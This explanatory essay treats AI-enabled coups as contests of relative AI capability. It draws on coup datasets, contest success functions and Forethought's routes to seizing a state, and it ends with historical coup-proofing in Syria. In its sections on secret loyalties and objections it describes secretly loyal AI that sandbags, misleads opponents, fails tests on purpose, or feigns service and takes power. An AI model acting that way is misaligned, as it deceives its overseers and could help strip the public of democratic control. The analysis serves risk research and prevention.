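# Coups and factional struggles as contests of relative AI capability

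## Coups, factions and the difference between enough AI and better AI

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, or by another elite, to take control of the government by force or the threat of it. Soldiers lead most coups. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence now ask whether AI could let a much smaller group do the same. Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought, who wrote a report on the subject with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gave two reasons to think so in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. First, a head of state who controls powerful AI and keeps anything similar from his opponents gains a political advantage over them. Second, sufficiently powerful AI could take over the work of officials and soldiers who might otherwise refuse to help.

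Keeping AI from opponents helps plotters only while the opponents' AI is worse than theirs. Replacing officials with AI depends on whether the AI can do their jobs, not on how good anyone else's AI is. Equally good AI in the hands of the army, the police and the courts therefore offers some protection if plotters need better AI than the people who could stop them, but it does little by itself if plotters only need AI that is good enough to replace officials. In that case, the danger begins as soon as they can get such AI.

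There is little direct evidence about AI in coups. Political scientists have counted coups for decades, and economists have modeled how relative strength decides a conflict, but there is no established measure of how much AI adds to a faction's strength.

### Coups, self-coups and factions

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared the definitions in 14 earlier sources and settled on a fairly narrow one. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting chief executive. Their example of a civilian attempt is Senegal in 1962, where Prime Minister Mamadou Dia tried to take power and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. They exclude mass uprisings, lawful pressure, and invasions such as the Tanzanian one that removed Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979.

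Research on AI needs a slightly wider definition of a coup, because the people who control powerful AI may hold no state post. If the executives of an AI company seized a government on their own, Powell and Thyne's rule would exclude the event from their data. The historical rates therefore provide no direct evidence about that case.

In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office seizes unlawful powers. Davidson, who also calls this an "executive coup", gives Venezuela as the best example. It was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. The usual method is to fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists, and nobody can say exactly when the old legal order ended. Powell and Thyne removed 52 seizures of power by sitting executives from their list of candidate events, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival*,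 a study of leaders who gain or keep power irregularly, also treats "autocoups" as a separate category. Separating self-coups from other coups is a problem for research on AI, because heads of state are among the people more likely to have a great deal of it.

A faction is a group inside the ruling elite, the security forces or an AI developer that can act together against other such groups. Ten thousand soldiers who each dislike the ruler are not a faction unless they can act together. On 29 August 2026, for example, soldiers in Niger fought forces loyal to the military government of General Abdourahamane Tchiani for several hours in the capital, Niamey. The coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou writes in The Conversation's *Niger’s failed coup is a warning to the Sahel’s military rulers* (2026) that the challengers reportedly included junior officers and frontline soldiers from the south-west,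 where jihadist groups had inflicted some of the army's heaviest losses and supplies were short. The government survived, and according to Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup* (2026) it relied on Russia's Africa Corps to put the plotters down. Niger's army therefore contained at least two factions, one of which had the backing of a foreign force.

In *Coup leaders*, a dataset covering 1950 to 2020, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found that high-ranking officers are the largest group of coup leaders and that civilians lead only a small number of coups.

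Coup-proofing is anything a ruler does to make a coup less likely or less likely to succeed. Under Tchiani, for instance, officers with personal ties to him have risen to politically sensitive posts. Counterbalancing is a form of coup-proofing that divides armed force among services with separate chains of command, as Kwame Nkrumah did in Ghana in the 1960s with a presidential guard. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of a book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, lists republican guards, secret police and civilian militias as the usual instruments, all outside the regular military command. Such a service is a counterweight if it could resist the military. De Bruin finds that counterweights make coups less likely to succeed but don't deter attempts.

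### How often coups happen, and how often they work

Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They count a coup as successful if the perpetrators held power for at least seven days, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. By that rule, the 1991 Soviet coup failed because the plotters displaced Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

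Powell and Thyne still maintain the data. At the end of August 2026 they provisionally added the Niger attempt and announced that larger updates, with substantial revisions, would follow within weeks, so any total is provisional. VOA's *Coups in Africa* (2023), using their data up to 3 October 2023, counts 492 attempts worldwide, of which 245 succeeded and 247 failed. That is a success rate of 49.8%, with between six and seven attempts a year. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* (2025), an agency report, records successful coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025 and an attempt in Benin soon afterwards. A few new events cannot change the success rate much, though the coming revisions might.

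Coup attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and have become rarer since. In Africa, which accounts for 220 of the 492 attempts, plotters succeeded 36% of the time in the 2000s and 64% of the time between 2020 and 2023, though there were only 14 attempts in the later period. Powell told VOA that coups are increasingly limited to the world's poorest countries, and Davidson says that military coups are very rare in mature democracies. Most of the data therefore comes from countries very different from the United States, where several of the leading AI developers are based, so a base rate from Sudan or Bolivia is weak guidance there.

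The 50% success rate also probably overstates a typical discontented faction's chances. Powell and Thyne count only overt attempts and leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. Plotters who expect to fail presumably never make an attempt, and nobody counts them. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a rival dataset at the University of Illinois, does include some abandoned or foiled plots. Its latest version covers 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that went no further. Including the conspiracies lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%.

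AI's influence could show up in coup statistics in two ways. Good AI could improve the odds of attempts that plotters would have made anyway, which would raise the success rate. It could also tempt weaker factions to try, which would make coup attempts more frequent while the success rate stayed flat or even fell.

### Enough AI, or better AI

A faction has sufficient capability if its AI is good enough to carry out a given task, and a capability edge if its AI is better than that of the rivals who could resist. A faction can have either without the other. Its AI may do everything it needs while a rival has better AI, or it may have the best AI in the country, but that AI may still not be good enough for the task.

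Whether a plotter needs enough AI or better AI depends on the obstacle. Suppose a ruler wants to search many years of personnel records for officials who once worked for the opposition. The records are a fixed obstacle, so the ruler needs only an AI that can read them accurately and quickly enough, even if the army has a better model. But if an archivist hides or falsifies files, the obstacle is no longer fixed, and the search becomes a contest between the ruler and the archivist.

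Breaking into a computer system that a rival's AI defends is different, because the capability needed depends on how good the rival's AI is, and the rival can improve it. An attacking AI that was good enough in January may fail in June without having become any worse.

It does not follow that the intruder needs the better AI. A defender has to cover every weak point and an intruder may need only one, so somewhat inferior AI could suffice. On the other hand, an intruder who has to stay hidden for months might need a large margin. Some notation helps. Let A be the plotters' AI and B the rivals', on an imaginary common scale. (Real AI has no single scale; a model may be excellent at code and poor at judging people.) Then a task succeeds if

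A ≥ T + cB

where T is the difficulty that the task would have with no opposition, and c says how far each improvement in the rivals' AI raises the bar. For the personnel records c is zero and only T matters. For the defended system c is positive, and the larger it is, the more the plotters depend on an edge. T does not vanish in that case, and this is easy to forget: an edge over a rival with no AI at all is worthless to a faction whose own AI falls short of T.

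A direct clash, such as a fight between two armed units for a ministry or a broadcasting station, has no threshold of this kind, because each side has to overcome the other. More strength can improve a side's odds but can't guarantee that it wins.

A real coup attempt would mix all of these, since its organisers have to find supporters, get past defences and perhaps fight. Whether a faction needs better AI than its rivals therefore depends on the task, and it may need that edge for one task but only adequate AI for the rest.

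### Contest success functions

Economists describe the odds in a conflict with a contest success function, a formula that converts each side's strength into a probability of winning. *Economics of Conflict* (2006), an overview of the field, compares its role in conflict theory to that of the production function in production theory. The best-known version goes back to Gordon Tullock, who used it in *Efficient rent-seeking* (1980) for people who spend resources to win a prize such as a monopoly. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) extended the idea to military combat, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns. It also compared Tullock's version, in which the odds depend on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, with one in which they depend on the difference.

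In the ratio form, the plotters' chance of winning is

P = a^k / (a^k + b^k)

where a is the plotters' strength, b is their rivals' strength, and k says how sharply strength decides the outcome. With k close to zero the contest is nearly a coin toss. As k grows without limit the larger force becomes certain to win, which, Hirshleifer notes, is the assumption behind the classic combat equations of Frederick Lanchester. He also remarks that one can weight each side's resources by a coefficient for how effective they are. AI can enter the formula there: let each side's strength be its number of troops times an AI multiplier.

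In an invented example, 2,000 plotters whose AI makes each of them worth three ordinary soldiers face 10,000 troops with a multiplier of 1. Then a is 6,000 and b is 10,000, so with k = 1 the plotters' chance of winning is 6,000/16,000, or 37.5%. If the troops' multiplier rises to 1.5, b becomes 15,000 and the plotters' chance falls to 28.6%, even though their own AI is as good as before. For even odds, a must equal b. Because the plotters are outnumbered five to one, their multiplier must be five times their rival's, whether the two multipliers are 5 and 1 or 50 and 10.

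The plotters' chance for other values of k, with the same troops:

| k | Both multipliers 1 | Plotters 3, rival 1 | Plotters 3, rival 1.5 | Plotters 5, rival 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 43.6% | 38.7% | 50% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 37.5% | 28.6% | 50% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 26.5% | 13.8% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 6.0% | 50% |

A small improvement on the other side hurts an inferior force more in a sharper contest. At k = 3 the rival's modest upgrade cuts the plotters' chance of success by two thirds. The plotters' gains from improving their own AI also depend on k. At k = 1 these gains diminish from the start. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 3 adds about 21 percentage points, and raising it from 3 to 5 adds 12.5. Above k = 1 the gains grow with each addition until the plotters' chance of success reaches a turning point, which Hirshleifer derives as P = (k − 1)/2k. That is 25% for k = 2 and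 33% for k = 3. A weak faction in a sharp contest would thus see accelerating gains from better AI while its odds were still well below even.

The plotters' chance also depends on whether their rivals fight together. In Hirshleifer's formula for any number of contestants, each side's chance of winning is its strength raised to the power k, divided by the sum of all sides' strengths raised to the same power. Suppose the 10,000 troops belong to three services of 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000, each fighting for itself. At k = 1 the plotters' chance stays the same. At k = 2 it rises from 26.5% to 48.6%, because they are now the strongest single contestant. This result depends entirely on the assumption that every service wants power for itself. If the services combined against the plotters, the plotters' chance at k = 2 would return to 26.5%.

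In the difference form, which follows a logistic curve, the plotters' chance is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(s(b − a)))

where s plays the part that k played before. The two forms agree about even odds, since P is 50% in both whenever a equals b, and five-to-one AI therefore remains the requirement in the example. Away from even odds they part company. Multiply both sides' AI by ten and the ratio form returns the same 37.5%, because only the ratio counts. In the difference form, count strength in thousands of ordinary soldiers and take s = 0.1. The plotters begin with 6 against 10 and a chance of 40%. After the tenfold improvement it is 60 against 100, and their chance is below 2%. If the difference form is right, general progress in AI is bad for the weaker side even when its AI keeps its relative lead.

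Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited a roughly idealised battle, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that stay effective. The difference form fits better where there are refuges, information is poor, and the winner tires or gets distracted. Conditions in a capital city during a coup seem much closer to those that suit the difference form.

A stronger reason for caution about the ratio form is that it doesn't allow for one side staying out of the fight. A side that commits nothing loses everything to even the smallest force, so in equilibrium both sides always commit something. Yet Powell and Thyne report that most coup attempts are bloodless, and it is not unusual for a garrison to stay in its barracks. The difference form allows one side to commit nothing. In one of Hirshleifer's numerical examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first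 side commits about 66 units of effort, the second commits none, and their chances of winning are 93% and 7%. The ratio form is therefore a convenient way to think about the odds once both sides have decided to fight, but a poor guide to whether they will.

### Hard cases

If no rival can resist, b is zero, and in the ratio form the plotters win with any force at all. Their edge is technically infinite, but it doesn't affect the outcome, since a company of soldiers with no AI would also win. The remaining question is whether the AI can do what seizing and running a government requires. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back amid widespread dissatisfaction, because the country could not function well while the rest of society refused to cooperate. AI that could replace the people who refuse would remove that difficulty, and to do so it would need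 to be good enough at their jobs, not better than somebody else's AI.

The number b counts only those who will fight. Davidson thinks it would be enough for 10% of the AI systems in question to be secretly loyal to the plotters if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. The plotters would then face almost no resistance. The reason their rivals cannot resist still matters, however. If the plotters' AI had locked the rivals out of their own communications a day earlier, the seizure would look unopposed even though it depended on an advantage in AI capability.

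Once both sides have more AI than they need to search personnel records, further progress on either side changes nothing. In a clash, how much AI is enough depends on what the other side has. Tasks are harder to classify when each side can do the job but only the first to finish benefits. For example, a ruler and a plotter may both own AI that can work out which commanders are wavering, and whoever knows first can approach them or dismiss them. Speed is then a capability advantage in itself, even though both sides' AI is sufficient. That advantage may not last, because when both can finish in minutes, a lead of a few seconds is probably too short for people to use.

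The remaining case is a rival with worse AI and far more troops, which is the situation of the 2,000 plotters. They have a threefold edge in AI and will more likely lose than win. "Better AI than the rival" is therefore too loose a condition for a clash: the edge has to be large enough to make up for the missing troops, and larger again if the plotters want to be confident. In the ratio form, the AI ratio they need for a chance P is

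(rival troops / plotters' troops) × (P / (1 − P))^(1/k)

To have a 90% chance of beating a force five times its size, the smaller force needs AI 45 times as effective as its rival's if k = 1, 15 times if k = 2, and about 10 times if k = 3. The larger force of 10,000 troops has even odds with AI one fifth as effective as its rival's, so a faction that already commands most of the soldiers can win a clash with worse AI.

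This formula assumes that AI multiplies troops, so a group of company insiders with no soldiers has no chance, even with the best AI in the world. AI that fights in its own right would change the result, because it adds to the count instead of multiplying it. If the 2,000 plotters also had 4,000 autonomous machines, each worth one ordinary soldier, they and their rivals would each have an effective strength of 10,000. The machines must be capable enough to do a soldier's job, but how many the plotters need depends on what the other side has.

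## Which routes to an AI-enabled coup need an edge over rivals

The most detailed account of how AI could help someone seize a state is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the report that Davidson wrote with Finnveden and Hadshar. They have three kinds of plotter in mind: heads of state, military officials, and the leaders of the companies or government projects that build the most advanced AI. Set out in steps, their argument is this:

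1. AI will surpass top human experts at the skills that matter most for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking.
2. Whoever controls such AI will be able to run it in enormous numbers.
3. At present even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and they can refuse.
4. AI that can do these people's jobs takes away their power to refuse.
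5. The AI may answer to very few people, because it is openly loyal to them, because it is secretly loyal to them, or because nobody else can use anything as good.
6. A small group, or even one person, could therefore stage a coup, including in an established democracy whose soldiers would refuse to take part today.

They calculate that by 2030 one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of its AI, each working about five times as many hours as a person, which is equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. They assume that AI will need no more computation than a human brain does for the same work, which nobody can yet know.

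Up to the fourth step the argument concerns sufficient capability. Rivals' AI comes in only with the question of who controls the machines.

### Loyalty and access

An AI system has singular loyalty when it openly obeys one person or small group above the law or the institution. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because the public and other officials would watch closely how an army programs its machines. But in one of its scenarios, an army facing the threat of war rushes to buy robots that replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. Davidson told AXRP host Daniel Filan that current US law might allow the military to program its robots to do whatever the commander-in-chief orders.

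A secretly loyal AI system covertly serves someone other than the people it appears to serve. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI project is the person most likely to arrange this. The danger grows once AI systems design their successors, because a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty down through later generations, including one that an army buys. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but in April 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to discover.

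Exclusive access means that only a few people can use certain AI capabilities. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because "different actors could keep each other in check". Wide access would not give the same protection against the two kinds of loyalty. For example, giving every legislator an excellent AI adviser would not stop robots outside the legislature that obey the president.

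They expect access to become more exclusive because frontier models are getting more expensive, governments may merge projects for security, and AI that does AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. Executives may also keep the best models from their own staff. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. That is roughly the gap between GPT-2, a barely coherent language model from 2019, and ChatGPT. A developer with a four-month lead would then be three years' worth of progress ahead of its nearest competitor.

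Forethought's footnotes list much of the considerable evidence on the other side. More than twenty groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, so developers with less money can often catch up within a year or two. Thieves may also copy a model. Exclusive access therefore looks hard to keep at the recent pace of AI progress, though it looks much easier to keep if progress accelerates, which may or may not happen.

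### Sorting the routes

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI and adds a fifth group, traditional coups and self-coups assisted by AI. A route requires an edge over rivals if it would fail once everyone in a position to resist had AI as good as the plotters', early enough to use it. Otherwise, the plotters need only AI that is capable enough to carry out the coup.

| Route | Would equal AI in rivals' hands stop it? | Rivals who matter |
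|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure covering all armed forces | No | None with weapons |
| Flawed command structure, with a second service running its own systems | Often | The second service |
| Secret loyalties in military AI | Probably, if auditors can also examine the model and its training | Auditors |
| Hacking of military AI | Usually | Defenders of the systems |
| Rapid, secret build-up of force | Usually | Intelligence services and armed forces |
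| Conventional coup or self-coup with AI assistance | For some tasks | Courts, parties, the press, commanders |

### A flawed command structure

If all of a country's armed force consists of AI systems that put one person's orders first, that person can order a coup and nobody with weapons is left to oppose it. The courts may have equally good AI, which may identify the orders as illegal within seconds, but they have no force to act on that finding. In the formula A ≥ T + cB, c is therefore zero, so the AI systems must be capable enough to do soldiers' work, but the person commanding them needs no edge over domestic rivals.

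A head of state must first get the machines into service, but he can use his formal authority to do so. He often commands the armed forces already, he can point to an emergency, and people may be reluctant to let machines judge for themselves which orders are lawful. Better AI advice than his opponents have would help him argue for deployment, but a popular president with a frightened public might succeed without it.

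The answer changes if a second service has its own AI systems. Suppose the army's machines obey the president, but the national guard's machines, which come from another supplier, obey the law and would fight a coup. The outcome of that clash would depend on the number and quality of the machines on each side and, perhaps to a lesser extent, on the human soldiers and police who would resist.

Military AI might also obey only lawful orders. Forethought suggests that a commander could then use AI advisers to find a legal justification that the military AI accepts, even one that human soldiers would not take seriously. His opponents would be the people who train and test the military AI. If they have equally good AI, they can look for the same loopholes and close many of them before he can use them. A plotter who needs such a justification therefore does need an edge over them, even when no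 rival service exists.

### Secret loyalties

A secretly loyal system has to pass inspection, so the plotter's opponents are the auditors. Forethought worries that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or that they will not have access to the model's internals and training data. If one company is far ahead of the rest, it may be the only organisation with the expertise to vet its own product. Forethought does not claim that hiding a loyalty is easier in principle than finding one.

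AI as capable as the plotter's would help auditors a great deal, but it can't make up for evidence that the company withholds. The plotter may therefore have an advantage from access alone, without having more capable AI.

The plotter also has to keep this advantage over auditors until the day of the coup. Auditors can come back a year later with better tools and may find a loyalty that the first inspection missed. Once the coup begins, the case resembles a flawed command structure, in which the systems only need to do their work and enough of the other forces must not intervene.

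A secret loyalty concealed by a lead in AI capability could also help preserve that lead. Forethought points out that secretly loyal AI might deliberately perform badly for everyone except its master, and might give his opponents misleading advice. They would then wrongly believe that their AI was as good as his. Knowing who has which model is therefore a poor way to judge who has an edge.

### Hacking

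Forethought itself says this route requires the attacker to have much more powerful cyber capabilities than everyone else. The gap has to be large because the attacker must seize or disable a large part of the armed forces at about the same time, before anyone can repair the damage.

The size of the capability gap an attacker needs depends on how varied the systems are. In a hypothetical country with five equally strong automated forces, suppose he has an even chance of breaking into each and needs at least four. He succeeds half the time if all five share one design and one flaw, but only 19% of the time if their flaws are unrelated. To restore even odds in the second case, he would need about a 69% chance against each force. Forethought worries about shared designs because AI from a single leading project might design most military systems in a hurry and reuse the same software.

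A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, argues that Claude Mythos has brought the hacking route closer. Anthropic at first considered the model too dangerous for public release because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic gave selected companies early access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could repair their systems before similarly capable models spread. The writer, who was new to the subject, notes that the hacking route depends on defenders being slower than attackers. Glasswing was meant to make defenders faster, which makes sense only if the outcome depends on their capability relative to that of attackers.

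The claim that a coup by hacking is now near is less convincing. Such a coup also needs a military made up largely of autonomous machines, which Mythos did not supply. Forethought judged in 2025 that existing military systems were neither autonomous nor widespread enough for hacking to produce a coup, and a better hacking model doesn't change that. The forum post also expects smaller groups to become able to disrupt infrastructure as such models spread. That could well happen where owners are slow to repair their systems. But disrupting infrastructure does not give a group command of an army, and defenders will have the same models.

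An outside attacker who broke into a developer's network could pose as someone with authority over its AI, or tamper with the AI's training. Letting only a few trusted people use the developer's best model therefore protects against misuse by the rest of its staff, but not against intruders.

### A rapid, secret build-up of force

A plotter who can't take control of the army's machines might build his own. At present that takes many people and a long time, and someone would notice. Forethought argues that AI could remove both obstacles. One project's AI might put more work into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and robots could run the factories without human workers who might reveal the plot. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also think someone outside the state could perhaps build an automated military from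 scratch, and that a company at the technological frontier could do it very fast.

Someone secretly building a military force needs an edge over the state, both to hide the work from its intelligence services and to defeat or paralyse its army once the force is ready. A state with equally good AI could search for unusual purchases and design countermeasures, and it would normally start with far more factories and weapons.

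A company could overcome that handicap only if its lead kept growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy model in which two economies follow the same path and one is some way ahead. Under ordinary exponential growth, the larger economy would stay larger by a constant factor. If growth itself accelerates, so that output at time t is e^(t²), an economy that is one unit of time ahead is larger by a factor of

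e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

which is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. A company that was only slightly ahead could in this way leave a whole state behind, even though the state was growing along the same path. The model is an illustration, and it contains no shortage of land, electricity or permits.

Those shortages are the main objection to the route, because physical production is slow and visible. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research least where it depends on slow or expensive experiments, and a new weapon needs testing as well as design. Mines, chip plants and power lines are hard to hide. However, they also calculate that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, and conclude that someone might build such a force quickly and secretly. A coup would need far fewer drones. But the calculation shows only that the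 drones could be stored in a small space, not that anyone could make the parts without suppliers, inspectors or neighbours noticing.

Forethought has a better reply, in which the company does most of the building in the open. It acquires factories and general-purpose robots for civilian production and converts them to military use only when the government tries to break it up. Antitrust cases often take years, and a monopoly is legal in the US if the company has not behaved anti-competitively. Forethought considers it riskier and less plausible for a chief executive to start with a secret army. Building in the open makes concealment less important, but the company still needs an edge in speed because it has to convert its factories faster than the state can react.

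A head of state could succeed with less of an edge over rivals. He might abuse official procurement to equip a personal guard, and his opponents would then be the legislators and officers who oversee the spending.

### Conventional coups and self-coups with AI assistance

AI could make ordinary coups more likely even if the plotters never used it, and regardless of whose AI is better. Forethought expects job losses and new political disputes to cause turmoil, which researchers have linked to both coups and the erosion of democracy. It also compares AI to oil, because a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, and poorer citizens have less power to resist.

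During the attempt itself, whether a president needs better AI than opponents depends on the task. To watch the population or replace officials who object, the president needs AI that can do the surveillance or the officials' work. But if the president uses AI to design election campaigns or exploit gaps in the constitution, opponents with equal AI can respond to each move by campaigning and going to court themselves. Davidson told Filan that self-coups involve a lot of push and pull, and recalled that opponents in Venezuela jailed the head of state for a while, but he got out, won re-election and ended up as an autocrat. Over a struggle that long, even a moderate edge might accumulate, but opponents also have years to obtain better AI.

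The size of such an edge is uncertain because, as Forethought acknowledges, it is unclear how far AI will surpass people at campaigning, persuasion and political strategy. Exclusive access to superhuman AI matters a great deal if the best human strategists are far from the limit of what anyone can achieve. If they are already close to that limit, the AI adds little and the opposition can compete using human advisers.

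The report's example of a military coup by traditional means depends on hacking. Most of the armed forces rely on one company's AI system for strategic advice. A few officers with exclusive cyber capabilities hack the system and use it to persuade their colleagues that the coup has already succeeded. The officers need an edge over whoever protects the system, but they don't need autonomous weapons, so this scenario is less remote than one that involves hacking an army of robots.

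### When a few battalions are enough

Every route through the military is easier if the plotters need only a small part of it. Forethought argues that a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep other forces from intervening, and cites three examples from De Bruin's book on coup prevention: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 in Ghana in 1981. These examples are all successes, so they don't show how often such small forces win.

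Gabon is a doubtful example in any case. Soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba in February 1964 (the report gives 1963), but French troops restored him within two days, so the coup failed by Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule. The 150 soldiers were enough only while other forces stayed out.

Filan objected that a group with a third of the military should lose to a group with two thirds. Davidson agreed, provided everyone in the larger group knew they were on the same side. He thought even a tenth of the military could succeed against forces who were unsure of one another and saw no sign of resistance.

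How large an AI edge plotters need depends on how many of their rivals fight back. Suppose the plotters hold 10% of the armed forces and everyone's AI is equally good. They have even odds only if eight ninths of the remaining forces stay out. If the plotters' AI is three times as effective as their rivals', two thirds must stay out. If it is nine times as effective, they have even odds against all the remaining forces.

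Whether a coup needs an edge also depends on what keeps the rivals passive. Forethought mentions intimidation, confusion, inertia and fear of bloodshed, none of which requires better AI than the rivals have. It adds that someone who can't make military systems fight for him might still be able to keep them from fighting against him. Doing this by giving orders requires authority over the systems, while doing it by hacking requires an edge over their defenders.

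### Objections to the scenarios as a whole

The scenarios assume AI far beyond today's. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that all three of their risk factors needed AI much more advanced than anything available in April 2025. They argue that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years, and that this is likely enough to justify preparing for it. That is a fair reason not to ignore the risk, but it doesn't show that any particular route is likely. The routes also need different levels of capability, since surveillance and legal advice require less advanced AI than a robot infantry does.

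If the capability threshold is very high, whoever crosses it first will have an edge over rivals for a while, whether or not the route requires one. During that period, it would be hard to tell whether a route requires an edge or only requires crossing the threshold. The difference appears when rivals catch up, because a president whose machines already obey him still has his opportunity, while a hacker who waited has lost his.

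Some experts doubt that AI will give one group that kind of superiority. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe a "dominance doctrine", in which the first to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field) could overpower everyone else. They say this would invite "snap coups" by whoever controlled the system. In the opposing "replacement doctrine", AI takes over some or most human work but never yields military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. If that is right, hacking a whole army or outbuilding the state looks very unlikely. A coup through a flawed command structure remains possible, at least if automation extends to soldiers, because the machines would have to replace an army rather than defeat one.

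Many experts also expect people to lose control of superintelligent AI, and a coup leader would be badly placed to prevent it because he could hardly ask other people to supervise his AI while most of them opposed the coup. Forethought allows for coups in which the AI only pretends to serve the plotters and later takes power for itself. Plotters therefore need AI that they can trust as well as AI that is capable enough.

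Finally, rivals might notice a plot in time to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that better surveillance, though useful to autocrats, could also help identify a group plotting a coup. Forethought replies that the leaders of an AI project might conceal how good their AI is. When it published its report, no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. A secretly loyal model could also fail tests on purpose. The reply works for coups that rely on hidden loyalties or hidden weapons.

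A president might demand obedient AI systems openly rather than in secret. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the press protests and officials resign, but the president goes ahead and the courts, under pressure, let him. Rivals who notice can do little unless they have some force or authority of their own. Some may try to install their own allies at the head of the AI companies. That would protect them from this president, but it would give their allies the same opportunity.

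## What happens to coups when rival armed services exist

The armed services that rulers set up to counterbalance their armies are the closest historical parallel to a rival who can resist a coup by force, so they are useful for studying how much relative strength matters. None of the services researchers have studied had advanced AI, so any lessons about AI drawn from them are inferences.

### How rulers build a counterweight

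Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) examines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, whose regimes had survived wars and internal crises in a region where coups were common. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. Quinlivan counts 15 successful coups in Syria alone between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power there in November 1970 and was still president almost three decades later.

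All three regimes gave sensitive posts to relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of the same religious community. They ran several security agencies that spied on the army and on one another. They also built what Quinlivan calls a parallel military to counterbalance the army and protect the regime. He says this force differs from the army in whom it obeys, whom it recruits and where it is based, but should have the same kinds of weapons.

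The parallel force reports to the ruler through a channel other than the defence ministry, so a general who controls the ministry can't simply order it to stand aside.

A parallel military force recruits people with special ties to the regime. The Saudi National Guard draws on tribes from the Nejd, the ruling family's heartland, that stood by the kingdom's founder during a revolt in 1929. The regular army recruits heavily from the Hejaz, which he conquered. But loyal communities are often small. Quinlivan calculates that a community needs more than 70,000 people to supply 10,000 men aged 20 to 39, roughly the lower ranks of one division, even if every man of that age serves. Iraq's Republican Guard grew from one brigade at the start of the war with Iran in 1980 to 28 brigades, and Saddam Hussein could no longer fill it with men from his home town of Tikrit. After the 1991 Gulf War he formed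 a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the ordinary one.

Quinlivan argues that the parallel force must be a real military force with the same kinds of weapons as the army, so that regular officers have to take it into account when they judge whether a coup would succeed. In Syria, for example, new T-72 tanks went first to the units around Damascus.

Finally, the force sits near the places that plotters must seize. The Saudis put their regular army in purpose-built military cities near the borders and based the larger National Guard units in Riyadh, Jeddah and Ha'il, between the army and the capital. This is why a parallel force can be much smaller than the army. It doesn't have to win a civil war, but it must be able to engage, and perhaps defeat, whatever disloyal units are close to the palace and the ministries. Quinlivan's figures for 1998 show how much the proportions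 varied:

| Country | Regular ground forces | Parallel forces |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 9 brigades | 8 National Guard brigades and a Royal Guard regiment |
| Iraq | 18 divisions | 6 Republican Guard divisions, 4 Special Republican Guard brigades and 2 special forces brigades |
| Syria | 9 divisions | 1 Republican Guard division and 1 special forces division |

Syria's parallel forces were outnumbered more than four to one nationwide, but each side's strength in the contest formulas includes only the forces that can reach the capital in the first hours.

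A parallel force can also stop a plot without fighting. The three regimes gave their regular officers good technical training, and Quinlivan argues that this made coups less likely. A skilled officer who may have to defeat the guard will want several times its combat power, so he must recruit more units, and each new conspirator might talk. If, for illustration, each commander he approaches has a 5% chance of giving him away, the risk of exposure is 14% with three commanders and 46% with twelve.

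### Syria, 1983–84

Quinlivan describes a succession crisis in Damascus that involved several such forces. In late 1983 Asad went into hospital, and there was widespread speculation that he was dying. He began to suspect that his brother Rifaat wanted to replace him. Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, which Asad had created to protect airfields and government buildings from the army's repeated coups. By 1982 they had four brigades, received new tanks and anti-aircraft missiles before other units, and were the largest force in the capital.

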